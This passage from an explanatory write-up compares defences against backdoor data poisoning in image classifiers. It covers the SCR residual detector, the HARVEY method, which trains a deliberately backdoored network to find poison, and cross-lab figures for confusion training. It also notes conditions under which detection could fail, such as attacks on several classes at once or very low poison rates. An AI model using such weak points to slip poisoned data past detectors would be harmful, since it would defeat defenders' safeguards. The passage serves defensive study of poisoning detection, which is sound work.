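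An example with two activations shows why this helps. Suppose the trusted samples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), λ is zero, and the trigger adds 0.3 to both activations. The trigger moves one poisoned sample from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.8) and another from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 1.1). The closest mixtures of the trusted samples are the two original positions, so both residuals are (0.3, 0.3). Subtracting the class average of (0.5, 0.5) instead would give residuals of (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6), making the shared shift harder to see.

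Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes. Most poison rates were 1% or 5%. The average detection rate was above 99.5% on each dataset, and the average false positive rate was below 2%. After they removed the detected samples and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1%. SCR removed nothing from the three datasets when they contained no poison.

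A detector with a low average false positive rate can still remove many clean images from one class. In one CIFAR-10 test, where the trigger worked only on images from a particular class, SCR flagged 5.9% of all clean images, or about 2,900. If these all came from the target class, that class lost more than half of its 5,000 clean images. Accuracy fell less than this suggests. Over all the CIFAR-10 attacks, accuracy on the target class averaged 93.0% after SCR's clean-up, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed only the poison.

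Yang and colleagues also tested the method with parts of it replaced. When they scored samples by the total size of the residual instead of its extent along the shared shift, average detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 25% on Tiny ImageNet and 16% on CIFAR-100. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel also relies on total distance, so it might do just as badly on these residuals. A linear SVM trained with a few confirmed poisoned samples could learn the direction of the shared shift, though they didn't test that.

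Step 5 was also essential. Without it, SCR flagged about half or more of the clean images, because it can find some shared shift in almost any class. But the step compares each class with the typical one, so it assumes the attacker has a single target class. Attacks on many classes at once could raise the typical shift, which would hide all of the attacks.

The amount of trusted data needed also grows with the number of classes. At thirty samples per class, someone has to check the labels of 300 samples for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

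### HARVEY: learning the backdoor first

A defender with no trusted data at all could use HARVEY, from Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. It deliberately trains a network to be as badly backdoored as possible, then uses that network to recognise the poison. It relies on earlier findings that networks generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. The procedure is:

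1. Train a network on all the data for 20 passes. Treat the half of the samples that it fits best as suspects.
2. Start a second network. Train it on the suspects for ten passes, then make it unlearn the other samples for one pass by increasing its errors on those it still classifies correctly.
3. Sort the whole dataset again. A sample counts as poisoned if the second network gives its label a probability above 50%.
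4. Take the best-fitted half of the samples that count as poisoned, add a few from every class, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with these as the suspects. The results settle after about ten rounds.
5. The final version of the second network still mistakes many clean images of the target class for poison. Use the version from the first round, which remembers more about ordinary images, to pick these out and return them to the clean data.
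6. Train the final model from scratch on the clean data, and discard the backdoored networks.

The rule in step 3 is the opposite of the one that Turner and colleagues tried, which treated badly fitted samples as suspicious. Both can work because the networks have learned from different data. A classifier trained on trusted images fits a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" badly, while a network trained mainly on such samples fits it well.

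Ten rounds take about 110 extra passes, though many cover only part of the data, and training the final model takes another 100. This is much more work than fitting an SVM to activations, but computing time may be easier to obtain than thousands of images that nobody could have tampered with.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks and report attack success below 2% in the worst case. The poisoning rates were high, at 10% of the dataset for most attacks. For the clean-label attack, they poisoned half of the target class in the smaller datasets and all of it in Tiny ImageNet. With 10% poison in 50,000 images, the first set of suspects could contain 5,000 poisoned images among 25,000, or 20%. With 0.2% poison, it could contain at most 100, or 0.4%. The second network would then start by learning mostly easy clean images, and later rounds might not recover.

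### Comparing the published figures

The figures for each method come from the team that designed it, and none of the three teams compared its method with the other two. However, Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested confusion training, the detector from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, which gives a rough check on how well results carry over from one laboratory to another.

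On CIFAR-10, the two teams got similar results with confusion training against the basic attack from *BadNets*, catching 93.9% of the poison in one test and 95.2% in the other. Against the blended attack by Qi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues report that it caught 86.7%, while Yang and colleagues report that it caught none. Differences in the poison rate or training settings could explain the gap.
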